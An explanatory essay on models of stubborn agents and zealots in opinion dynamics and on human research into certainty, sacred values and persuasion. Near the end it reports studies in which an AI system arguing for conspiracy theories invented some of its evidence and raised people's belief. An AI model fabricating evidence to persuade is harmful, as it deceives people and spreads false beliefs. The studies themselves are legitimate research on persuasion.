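A party that has lost its whole stake in a shared machine can still win followers, since it needs neither money nor a vote to persuade others. Mathematical models of persuasion consist of agents that adjust their opinions to one another and a few stubborn agents that keep stating their opinions but never change them. In several of these models, the stubborn agents eventually determine everyone's opinions, whether or not they are right. How worrying that is depends on each model's assumptions about the listeners.

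### Averaging with an agent that won't move

The social psychologist John French proposed the simplest of these models in the 1950s, and the statistician Morris DeGroot later generalized it. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as a credence. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own:

new opinion of agent i = w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + …

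Here x_1 is agent 1's current opinion, w_i1 is the weight that agent i gives it, and each agent's weights add up to 1. A stubborn agent gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

French wanted to measure social power, meaning how much an agent's starting opinion counts in the group's final opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives an example with three agents in a line, each of which repeatedly averages its own opinion equally with those of its immediate neighbours. They end up agreeing, and the middle agent's starting opinion counts for 3/7 of the result and each end agent's for 2/7. But if one of the end agents is stubborn, meaning it never changes its opinion, the other two end up adopting that opinion regardless of where they started.

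The same thing happens in any group where everyone hears a single stubborn agent, directly or through others.

1. Measure each agent's gap, the distance between its opinion and the stubborn agent's. The stubborn agent's own gap is always 0. Let D be the largest gap in the group.
2. An agent that gives the stubborn one a weight of w has a gap of at most (1 − w) × D after one round, because a share w of its new opinion comes from an agent with no gap.
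3. Other agents hear the stubborn one only through a chain of listeners. Suppose no chain has more than m links, and each agent in a chain gives the next a weight of at least w. After m rounds, a share of at least w^m of every opinion comes from the stubborn agent, so the largest gap is at most (1 − w^m) × D.
4. The next m rounds shrink the largest gap by at least the same factor, and so on, so it goes to 0.

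If a listener gives the stubborn agent's opinion a weight of 1% and its own 99%, the gap between their opinions shrinks by 1% each round. It falls to a hundredth of its original size in about 460 rounds, since 0.99^460 is about 0.01. A second listener who hears only the first, also with a weight of 1%, takes about 660 rounds to come equally close to the stubborn agent's opinion.

The weight that others give an agent who never changes its mind affects how long the group takes to reach a consensus, but not what that consensus is. In a group of 1,000 agents who all give one another equal weight, each starting opinion would normally count for a thousandth of the consensus. If one agent never changes its opinion, that opinion becomes the consensus, even though the others give it no more weight than before. This happens whether or not the opinion is accurate.

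That group also moves slowly toward the stubborn agent's opinion. The gap takes about 4,600 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its original size, which is more than twelve years at one round a day. The model leaves out what people would normally learn about the subject from other sources in that time. If a listener also gives a weight of 1% to an instrument that always shows the true value, the instrument acts like a second stubborn agent, and the listener never fully adopts the first agent's opinion.

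A listener who hears two opposed stubborn agents settles at the average of their opinions, weighted by how much it listens to each. If it gives a weight of 2% to one whose opinion is 1, and 1% to another whose opinion is 0, it settles at 2/3. For larger networks, Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, relate the outcome to a random walk. The walk starts at a listener and moves from each listener to an agent it hears, with a probability equal to the weight it gives that agent, until it reaches a stubborn agent. The chance of reaching a particular stubborn agent first is the weight of that agent's opinion in the starting listener's final opinion. For example, if three listeners stand in a line between stubborn agents at 1 and 0, and each averages its two neighbours, they settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

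Ghaderi and Srikant also allow for partly stubborn agents, which always give some weight to their starting opinion. An agent that gives equal weight to its starting opinion and to one fully stubborn neighbour settles halfway between the two opinions. So a lone dogmatist wins everyone over only if no listener keeps giving weight to its own starting opinion or to outside evidence.

Opinions settle in these examples because everyone averages in every round. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) models agents who meet at random instead. If the stubborn agents disagree, the others' opinions keep fluctuating and never reach a consensus.

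### Zealots in the voter model

In the voter model, each agent holds one of only two opinions, whereas an averaging listener can take any position between two extremes. At each step, a random voter adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. A finite population without stubborn agents eventually agrees. If all its members have the same number of neighbours, the chance that it agrees on a given opinion equals the share of voters who started with it.

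Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, added one zealot to an infinite grid of voters. The zealot's neighbours can sway it, but it keeps reverting to its favourite opinion. On a line or a flat grid, every voter eventually adopts the zealot's opinion, although this is extremely slow on the flat grid. In three dimensions, the zealot's influence weakens with distance. In one case, a voter about three grid spacings away ends up with roughly a 51.7% chance of sharing the zealot's opinion, up from 50%.

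The difference comes from random walks again. Tracing a voter's opinion back to the neighbour the voter copied, then to whoever that neighbour copied, and so on, gives a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, the walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, studied a population with two opinions, which they call Democrat and Republican, and some zealots on each side who never change. If any ordinary voter can copy any other voter, conversions among ordinary voters cancel out on average, since an ordinary Democrat is as likely to copy an ordinary Republican as the reverse. Democratic zealots make converts at a rate proportional to their number times the number of ordinary Republicans, and Republican zealots do the same in the other direction. The two rates are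 equal when ordinary voters are split in the same ratio as the zealots. So with 20 Democratic zealots and 10 Republican ones among a million voters, two-thirds of the population will be Democrats on average in the long run, whatever the ordinary voters thought at first.

Opinions approach this balance very slowly when zealots are few, because the rate of approach equals the zealots' share of the population. If zealots make up 1% of voters, the distance from the balance falls to a hundredth of its initial value after each voter has had about 460 turns, as in the averaging example. With 30 zealots in a million voters, the same drop takes about 150,000 turns per voter.

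A few zealots on each side are also enough to prevent a lasting majority. With one on each side, Mobilia and colleagues found that every split of the population is equally likely at any given moment. With 50 on each side, the split typically stays within about five percentage points of even. The size of these swings depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on whether there are a thousand voters or a million. The paper compares its simulations with American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004. Excluding elections where candidates outside the top two won a substantial share, the winner's share of the vote ranged from 47.8% to 61.05%. The resemblance is weak evidence for the model, since parties also keep elections close by changing their positions to attract votes.

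In the voter model, voters have no confidence in their own opinions. Each voter copies someone picked at random, regardless of why that person holds their opinion or whether anything could change it.

### The tipping point in the naming game

In both models so far, a lone stubborn agent can eventually win over a finite population. In the naming game, a stubborn minority usually fails to convert the others until it reaches a certain size, and then it converts them quickly.

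*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version with two names, A and B, for the same thing. Each agent has a list containing one or both names. At each step, a random speaker says a name from its list to a random listener. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete the other name. Otherwise, the listener adds the name to its list. A fraction p of the agents are committed to A and never change their lists, and everyone else starts with B alone.

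Suppose p is 5%. A listener with only B who hears A then has both names. To drop B, it normally has to take part in another exchange in which someone says A, but most of the agents it meets say B, and one successful exchange of B deletes A. For this case, Xie and colleagues' equations have a stable state in which about 89% of the population has only B, between 5% and 6% has both names, and less than 1% consists of uncommitted agents with only A.

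As p grows, more listeners hear A a second time before B wipes out the first. These converts then say A themselves, which makes further conversions likelier. Xie and colleagues calculate that the state dominated by B disappears when p reaches

p = 5/2 − (3/2)(∛(5 + √24) − 1)² − (3/2)(∛(5 − √24) − 1)²,

which is about 9.8%. The change is abrupt. Just below this tipping point, about 65% of the population still has only B, and just above it, everyone ends up with A.

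A finite population below the tipping point also eventually adopts A, through a long enough run of luck. But the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. Above the tipping point, the time grows only logarithmically, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount.

These figures are for a population in which anyone can talk to anyone. Xie and colleagues found similar behaviour on sparse random networks, and Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, showed that a tipping point exists in a whole family of related games. The position of the tipping point depends much more on the details of the model. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) lets only the listener update after an exchange, which lowers the tipping point. According to *The Emergence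 of Consensus* (2017), the tipping point can be much higher if agents vary in how committed they are. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), agents talk in groups and communicate imperfectly, and in one example a single committed agent overturns the convention of an entire social network.

| Version of the naming game | Committed share that tips the population |
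|---|---|
| Speaker and listener both update | About 10% |
| Only the listener updates | About 7% |
| Agents vary in how committed they are | 10% to 40% |
| Group conversations with imperfect communication | 0.3% (1 agent in 327) in one simulation |

*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller committed minority is enough when the uncommitted agents are divided among more opinions. A review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), reports estimates of the critical share from 3.5% to 40% across models and real cases. Because the estimates vary so widely, the 10% figure is best treated as a property of one set of rules. Only experiments with human groups can show whether people follow similar rules.

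The naming game assumes that listeners have very short memories, so an agent that has heard B a thousand times and A twice may drop B altogether. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model suits cases where people lose little by switching, or where they change without deliberating. It may fit the spread of slang, but most people don't change their religion so readily.

### Lassiter's simulation of rival dogmatists

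*Dogmatism and Domination* (Lassiter 2023) uses a simulation to study how much a camp gains by having more dogmatists than its rival. The simulation places 1,681 agents on a 41-by-41 grid. Each agent has an attitude from 1 to 5, as on a survey scale, and about a fifth of the agents start with each attitude. Only the camps at the two ends, 1 and 5, start with dogmatists.

An agent is a dogmatist if its probability of belief change, the chance that it adopts the attitude of someone who talks to it, is 0. For everyone else, this probability is at most 0.05. It falls as the two attitudes get further apart, so a listener with attitude 1 is only a quarter as likely to adopt attitude 5 as to adopt attitude 2.

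A run lasts 100 time steps. At every step, each agent speaks to one of its eight neighbours with probability 0.94 and to a neighbour's neighbour with probability 0.04. The rest of the time it speaks to nobody and adopts an attitude from its own memory, which stores between 2 and 10 past attitudes. If its memory fills up with a single attitude, its probability of changing its belief may start to fall, and Lassiter compares three patterns of decline with no decline. He says the probability reaches 0 after 20 steps under each pattern, though the printed formula for the linear one would bring it to 0 in four steps.

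Lassiter varied the memory size, the pattern of decline, the initial number of dogmatists, and the ratio of one camp's dogmatists to the other's, which ranged from 1.05:1 to 10:1. He ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 1.12 million runs. Some ratios came up in more combinations than others, so he analysed a random sample of 10,000 runs for each ratio.

| Dogmatists in camp 5 for each one in camp 1 | Result |
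|---|---|
| 1 | Each of the two camps ends with 38% of the population on average |
| 1.8 | Camp 5 ends up larger than camp 1 in over 98% of runs |
| 2.1 | Camp 5 has an average of more than half the population |
| 3.25 | Camp 5 wins almost every run |
| 4.75 | Camp 1 ends with less than the fifth it started with |

Lassiter reports that camp 5 wins a "majority" in 65% of runs when it has only 10% more dogmatists than camp 1. He presumably means that camp 5 ends up with a larger share than camp 1, because its average share doesn't pass one half until it has about twice as many dogmatists.

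Camp 5 gains most as the ratio rises from 1.05 to about 2.5. Beyond that, each extra dogmatist brings in fewer followers. The gains are also smaller when memories are short and openness declines exponentially, because agents then stop listening soon after they settle on an attitude, and the extra dogmatists have less time to influence them.

Some agents never change their attitude even though their probability of belief change is above 0, because everyone around them agrees with them. Lassiter calls these agents external dogmatists, and calls those with a probability of 0 internal dogmatists. An external dogmatist would change its mind if it moved to another part of the grid. External dogmatists outnumbered internal ones by about 3.5 to 1, and Lassiter found that they made slightly more converts after allowing for their numbers. This fits the rules of the model, since a listener's response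 doesn't depend on why the speaker is immovable. He suggests that the two kinds together maintain "epistemic bubbles", groups whose members don't hear other views. The internal dogmatists keep a bubble from collapsing when it shrinks at the edges.

The set-up partly determines the results. Dogmatists count as members of their own camp and can never leave it, so a camp with more of them has fewer members to lose. The highest ratios were also possible only where camp 1 had very few dogmatists. Camp 5 starts with a fifth of the population, so it can have ten times as many dogmatists as camp 1 only if camp 1's make up at most 2% of the population. The runs are also short, at 100 steps. An ordinary agent hears about one speaker per step, so at a probability of 0.05 it would change its mind through persuasion at most about five times per run, on average. At the end of an evenly matched run, the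 three middle camps together still have almost a quarter of the population, and the run is too short to show where those agents would eventually go.

Lassiter says the probability of belief change applies to Bayesian agents, averaging agents and others, because it concerns only whether agents change their minds, not how. But a Bayesian's chance of changing its mind depends on whether it considers the speaker's opinion informative, whereas an agent in the simulation responds to a dogmatist exactly as it would to anyone else with the same attitude.

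### Why an informed listener shouldn't move

To a Bayesian listener, another agent's assertion is evidence like any other. Its force is the likelihood ratio

P(the speaker asserts H | H is true) / P(the speaker asserts H | H is false).

If a speaker would assert H whether or not it is true, the probability of the assertion is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore also 1, and the listener's odds on H don't change. Repeating the assertion doesn't change them either, because each repetition multiplies the odds by 1. Great sacrifices for the cause may show that the speaker is certain, but they are no evidence for H if the speaker would have been just as certain had H been false.

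Usually the listener doesn't know what kind of speaker it is hearing. Suppose the speaker is either a dogmatist who always asserts H or a responsive speaker who is right 90% of the time. A listener that starts with a credence of 0.5 in H hears the speaker assert it.

| Chance that the speaker is a dogmatist | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.83 |
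| 50% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

A dogmatist whom the listener can't identify therefore has some influence, but only because the people it resembles are reliable. The longer it talks, the easier it is to identify. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is a dogmatist, and then a result comes out that would make a responsive speaker withdraw the claim nine times in ten. If this speaker repeats the claim anyway, that chance rises to 91%.

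An agent that will never change its mind may still have formed its belief in a way that was sensitive to the truth. Someone who became certain of a theorem by checking a proof may never change their mind again, but they probably wouldn't be certain if the theorem were false. Their first assertion of the theorem is therefore good evidence, although repeating it adds no further evidence. This limits the discounting argument, because a listener needs to know how a dogmatist came by its belief as well as how firmly it holds it.

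A dogmatist can also pass on evidence that counts whether or not anyone trusts the dogmatist. In a model by Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, which Lassiter describes, policymakers nearly always reach the truth if they listen to scientists directly, but nearly always reach the propagandists' conclusion if propagandists control what they hear. Suppose ten studies test a claim, and each is 60% likely to support it if it is true and 40% likely if it is false. Four support it, and a propagandist forwards only those. A listener who takes them at face value goes from a credence of 0.5 to 0.84. A listener who knows that there were ten studies, and that the propagandist forwards every favourable one, infers that the other six went against the claim and drops to 0.31.

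Listeners who average opinions make a different mistake, which is failing to allow for repetition in what they hear. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this persuasion bias. Among listeners with this bias, a speaker's influence depends on how well connected it is as well as on how accurate it is. Giving a stranger's opinion a weight of 1% may be sensible the first time, and doing so once would close 1% of the gap between the two opinions. But the listener in the averaging model treats the same opinion as news 460 times, and so closes 99% of the gap.

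Ignoring the dogmatist doesn't protect an agent from its influence if others still listen. Suppose 999 agents average equally over one another, and only one of them also listens to the dogmatist, with a weight of 1%. The other 998 give the dogmatist no weight, but by the earlier proof they still end up agreeing with it, because its opinion reaches them through their colleague. To prevent this, they would have to know where their colleague's opinion came from and discount that too, which is hard in a large network. But the gap between the group's opinion and the dogmatist's would take about 460,000 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its original size, or more than 1,200 years at one round a day, so a group in which nearly everyone discounts the dogmatist is safe in practice.

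The discounting argument is much weaker against committed agents in the naming game, because there is no fact about which name is correct. People who want to be understood should use the name that others use, even if they know exactly which of those others are committed to it. But a listener who kept count and cared equally about being understood by everyone would switch only when more than half of the people it talks to say A. A committed 10% succeeds in the model because listeners forget the majority so easily.

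A dogmatist can influence a Bayesian listener on a question of fact only as long as the listener doesn't realise that the dogmatist would say the same thing regardless of the evidence. A dogmatist who wants converts therefore does better to seem open to argument. In the game of chicken, by contrast, immovable drivers benefit only if others recognise them as immovable.

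## Certainty, commitment and influence in people

These models define dogmatists as agents who never change their minds. People are harder to classify, since someone who claims to be completely certain may give way to a good argument, and someone who admits to doubts may still refuse any compromise. How certain people say they are, what they refuse to trade and whether they fail to update are separate questions, but questionnaires often combine them into a single score.

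### Claims of certainty

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that each answer was right. When people gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong about one time in ten. Most were also willing to bet on their stated odds, so they apparently meant them. The participants were overconfident, but nothing suggests that they would have rejected a correction from an encyclopaedia. Someone with a credence of exactly 1 in an answer would rather bet on it than bet against drawing a black ball from Lindley's urn, even if only one ball in a trillion were black. Probably few people would still prefer to bet on their answer at those odds.

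The closest human cases may be delusions. From 1959 to 1961 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at a psychiatric hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, each of whom believed that he was Christ. The men met every day, and none of them gave up the belief. One decided that the other two were dead and that machines inside them did the talking. Another dismissed the others' claims because they were patients in a mental hospital. An agent with credence 1 would deal with contrary evidence in the same way, but three patients can't tell us much about ordinary believers.

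Rokeach set out a broader theory of dogmatism in *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960). He wanted a measure that would identify rigid communists as well as rigid conservatives, so he looked at how people organise their beliefs rather than what the beliefs are about. In a closed mind, beliefs about authority are central, and the person judges new information largely by who endorses it rather than on its merits. On this account, a party member who readily reverses an opinion on the day the party does is still dogmatic, because their trust in the party hasn't changed.

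His questionnaire doesn't isolate that trust. It includes an item about certainty (that probably only one of the world's philosophies is correct) and another about commitment (that a man who doesn't believe in some great cause hasn't really lived), so two people can get the same score for quite different reasons. Agreement also always counts as dogmatic, so someone who tends to agree with any questionnaire item will look closed-minded.

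### Refusing to trade

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied commitment more directly. He calls a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and spending a million dollars on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they preferred him to take his time. So people seem to object to comparing a life with money, as well as to choosing the money.

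A sacred value takes absolute priority, as a shutdown instruction does in some AI designs. For example, someone can refuse to sell a family grave at any price without being certain of any disputed fact.

People who refuse money for a concession may still respond to other offers. In 2007 the anthropologist Scott Atran and three colleagues, including Jeremy Ginges, published surveys of about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Among those who rejected such a concession on principle, adding a large payment to the deal increased anger and support for violence. They reacted less badly when the other side made a painful symbolic concession of its own. If they had only been holding out for a high price, the money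 should have helped at least a little. Because the deals were hypothetical, a real negotiation could go differently.

Some refusals are also weaker than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who had called a value absolute often backed down when asked to think of counterexamples, or when the harm to that value was small or improbable. According to the review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, one study found that opponents of genetically modified food were often moral absolutists who resisted arguments about risks and benefits. But a later series of studies suggested that most of these supposed absolutists either hadn't understood the key question or couldn't give a valid answer to it.

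The philosopher Paul Katsafanas made sacred values part of a definition of fanaticism in a 2019 article, *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*. He calls the fanatic's commitment dialectically invulnerable. A fanatic may enjoy debating and be good at it, but losing the debate wouldn't weaken the commitment. A merely foundational belief, by contrast, can be open to defeat. Dialectical invulnerability isn't enough for fanaticism, since plenty of decent people hold to human equality in the same way. Katsafanas adds that the fanatic's sense of identity depends on the value, that they feel threatened when other people don't accept it, and that they identify with a group that shares it.

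On Katsafanas's view, certainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for fanaticism. A fanatic might have serious private doubts about the creed and fight harder because of them. The account also explains why fanatics often turn on outsiders, which high credence alone doesn't explain. I find it more convincing on those points than on the group requirement, because a solitary assassin with a private cause seems fanatical. The analysis is philosophical, so finding out how many people fit it would take empirical research.

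### Trapped priors

A person can also fail to learn because of how they process evidence. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls the result a trapped prior. He starts from the idea that the brain mixes raw sensation with expectation before anything reaches awareness. For example, many people say that white wine dyed red tastes like red wine.

Suppose someone with a phobia of dogs sits in a room with a calm Rottweiler. Their fear makes a whine sound like a growl, and they leave with what feels like new evidence that dogs are dangerous. In effect, they have counted their prior twice, once when it shaped what they heard and again when they updated on what they heard.

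A made-up example shows how this could trap someone who fears dogs. Each calm encounter favours "dogs are safe" by 2 to 1, but the person's fear distorts the evidence by adding a tenth of their current log odds in favour of danger. If they start at 100 to 1 in favour of danger, the distortion multiplies the odds by about 1.6 while the real evidence halves them, so the fear shrinks. At 10,000 to 1, the distortion multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which outweighs the halving, so the fear grows.

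| Odds that dogs are dangerous at the start | After ten calm encounters, with ordinary updating | After ten calm encounters, with the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 380,000 to 1 |

The turning point is at odds of about 1,000 to 1. Someone above it becomes more afraid with every friendly dog they meet, even though their credence was never 1. It also matters whether the evidence comes all at once or in pieces. Ten encounters at 2 to 1 add up to about 1,000 to 1. If the more frightened person got all of that evidence in a single experience, their odds would fall to about 25 to 1, and after that even ordinary encounters would help. An ordinary Bayesian would end up with the same odds either way. This fits Alexander's guess that trapped priors are probably stuck only relative to the evidence people normally encounter.

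He thinks emotion makes a trap more likely, because the brain may protect itself from an unbearable experience by taking in less of it. But he stresses that the basic fault is in the reasoning, and that a threat-assessment program with no feelings could have the same fault.

His evidence from phobias is that gradual exposure works, starting with pictures of dogs and moving on to puppies, whereas locking a patient in with a Rottweiler doesn't. But therapists have often succeeded with flooding, the abrupt method, which patients dislike. In 1989 the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported that most of 20 patients with specific phobias improved greatly after one session of a few hours. Öst's sessions also moved in steps, so they don't refute the idea, but they suggest that many phobias aren't trapped very firmly.

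For politics, Alexander cites a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, one favouring each side. On a scale from −8 to 8, conservatives rated the methods of the study that supported their view at about +2 and the other study's methods at about −2, and liberals showed nearly the same gap in reverse. Both groups said they had become more certain. However, participants were reporting their own changes in view, and later researchers who measured attitudes before and after reading found much less polarization. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on more than 10,000 people and 52 issues and reported in 2019 that corrections almost never made people believe a false claim more strongly.

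Alexander also mentions the flying-saucer group described in *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Leon Festinger and two colleagues. The group's members supposedly became more fervent after the world failed to end, but in 2025 Thomas Kelly, who had read Festinger's archived papers, argued that the group soon broke up and that the researchers had interfered with it. Alexander also hoped that partisans might moderate their views if asked to explain exactly how their favoured policy would work. One well-known study had found this effect, but three close replications published in 2021 did not.

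The mechanism is still plausible for some phobias, but as a general theory of political belief it predicts more backfiring than researchers have found. People can also be stubborn without any faulty mechanism. In Alexander's example, a friend in California claims to have seen a polar bear on the way to work. Doubting the friend is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and so is a partisan's doubt about a newspaper they distrust, given the partisan's priors.

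### Radical beliefs and insight into errors

Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, used a task unrelated to politics, because bad reasoning about politics is hard to tell from loyalty. Participants judged which of two flickering patches contained more dots and rated their confidence. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time, and pay depended on how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. They also answered political questionnaires, from which Rollwage and colleagues calculated a score for "dogmatic intolerance". People on the far left and the far right both tended to score high. The experiment had 381 American participants, and a repeat had 417.

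More dogmatic people did as well on the task as others and weren't more confident overall. But their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, mainly because they stayed too confident in their wrong answers. The effect is small, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in dogmatism scores. In a random pair of participants, the more dogmatic one would have poorer insight into their own accuracy about 54% of the time.

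In a further task, participants saw more dots after they had made their choice. Dogmatic people raised their confidence as much as others did when the choice had been right, but lowered it less when it had been wrong. Of the explanations Rollwage and colleagues compared, the one that best fitted the differences in radicalism was that people add a fixed amount of evidence in favour of whatever they have already chosen. This bias resembles a trapped prior, because people's earlier judgment affects how they take in new evidence, but it is too weak to trap anyone, since even the most radical tenth of participants lowered their confidence when the new dots counted against their choice.

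So the experiment measures a partial failure to update, and its questionnaire mixes rigid belief with intolerance of opponents. It doesn't show whether poor insight makes people dogmatic. A related 2020 study from the same laboratory, with more than 700 participants, found that dogmatic people were less inclined to look for more information when unsure.

### Conspiracy theories and conversations with an AI

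Psychologists have often treated belief in conspiracy theories as a model case of resistance to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never heard a good enough reply. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI system, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against those reasons in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group chatted with the same system about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

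Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, belief fell by about 20%. In the first, the treated group's belief fell 16.8 points more than the control group's (a standardized effect of 1.15) and had hardly recovered after two months. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (0.79). Average belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points, with a margin of error from almost 0 to 11.

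Many participants began at maximum confidence, and Costello and colleagues found that the treatment also worked for strongly attached believers. Anyone who conditionalized and moved from 100 to 80 because of an argument can't have started with a credence of 1. Participants who mark the top of a scale are claiming certainty, but they may only mean that they are very sure.

On the other hand, the average belief fell only from around 80 to the low sixties. If we read the ratings as credences, that is like receiving evidence against the theory with a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 to 1. About 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters still leaned towards believing the theory or were undecided. The psychologist Robbie Sutton makes this objection in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in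 conspiracy theories*. He adds that the longings that drew people to the theory are still there.

The 2024 paper also had problems with its data, and in 2026 *Science*, which had published it, issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that a corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%. The exact effects quoted above come from the original version. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan,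 who wasn't part of the team, reports that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments.

Follow-up studies have tested why the conversations work. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in experiments with 1,290 and 903 believers. The effect changed little when the AI announced that it meant to persuade, framed the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its answers or sent a single message instead of having a conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts and arguments. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect persists when participants think they are talking to a human. Believers in these studies seem to have responded to the evidence itself.

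The effect is smaller when less evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Little was known about the Trump gunman, so the AI more often urged caution while the facts were unclear. Belief dropped by about 7 points in both cases.

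AI can also push people toward conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards.

| What the AI argued | Participants | Average change in belief (points out of 100) |
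|---|---|---|
| Against a familiar theory that the person believed | 2,190 in two experiments | −16.8 and −12.3, relative to the control group |
| Against a theory about the Trump shooting | 472 | −7.0, relative to the control group |
| Against a theory about the Kirk shooting | 1,042 | −7.5, relative to the control group |
| Against a theory that the person was unsure about | 1,092, together with the next row | −12.1, from before to after |
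| For a theory that the person was unsure about | See the row above | +13.6, from before to after |

The last two rows show that participants were open to evidence but not good at checking it, so the other rows don't prove that people track the truth. Participants changed their beliefs about as much in response to bad arguments as to good ones, and the AI had invented some of its evidence. A later conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its starting level. When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of the AI to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by less than 5 points but could still lower it by 11.

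These results don't show that a fanatic would change their mind. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to discuss their belief, and few of them are likely to have belonged to groups organised around it. Changing a belief may also leave commitment unchanged. In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations had no effect on support for political violence, although support was already too low to fall much. The 2024 paper found no clear effect on people's willingness to join a protest for the theory, largely because willingness was also low to begin with. However, Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that an experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed such a theory reduced their belief, and that those who had been hostile to Jews came to view them more favourably.

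### How confidence wins and loses influence

People can gain influence simply by seeming sure of themselves. In 2009 the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had small groups solve maths problems together. Members with dominant personalities were no better at maths, but they gained more influence because the others thought them more competent. The dominant members tended to speak first, and 94% of the time the groups adopted the first answer anyone proposed.

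Anderson and three colleagues then studied overconfidence in experiments published in 2012. In one of them, business students said which historical names and events they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented ones had higher status in their project groups at the end of the term. This is a clear case of influence that exceeds accuracy. But the students overrated themselves by some limited amount, and nobody tested whether they would change their minds. The experiment links status to confidence, and an open-minded person can also be very confident.

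Confident people may lose their advantage when their errors come to light. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people judged the testimony of two witnesses. One was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the main point but unsure about a minor detail. People initially found the first witness more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about the detail, they trusted the one who had expressed doubt. A Bayesian listener would discount a dogmatist in much the same way.

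In 2013, however, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore found that overconfident people largely kept their status even after the group learned how well they had actually done. Tenney, Anderson, Moore and others offered an explanation in 2019. People who had expressed their confidence in words lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, but those who had shown it through posture and tone of voice mostly didn't, because they could deny having claimed anything. Someone with unearned influence is therefore more likely to keep it by showing confidence nonverbally than by stating a credence of 1, or any other number that others can check.

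Refusing to change one's answer is a different tactic from sounding sure, and Serge Moscovici and colleagues tested it in 1969. They showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the others said "green" on about 8% of trials, compared with about 1% when the two were inconsistent. Consistency made the two more influential, but even then the others rarely went along with them.

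The sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues found a much larger effect when there was no correct answer. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), 194 people played a version of the naming game in ten online groups. In each round, pairs of players earned money if they chose the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates usually won over most of the other players if they made up at least about a quarter of the group, but failed to establish their name if they made up less. In one case, a single extra confederate seems to have made the difference between failure and success.

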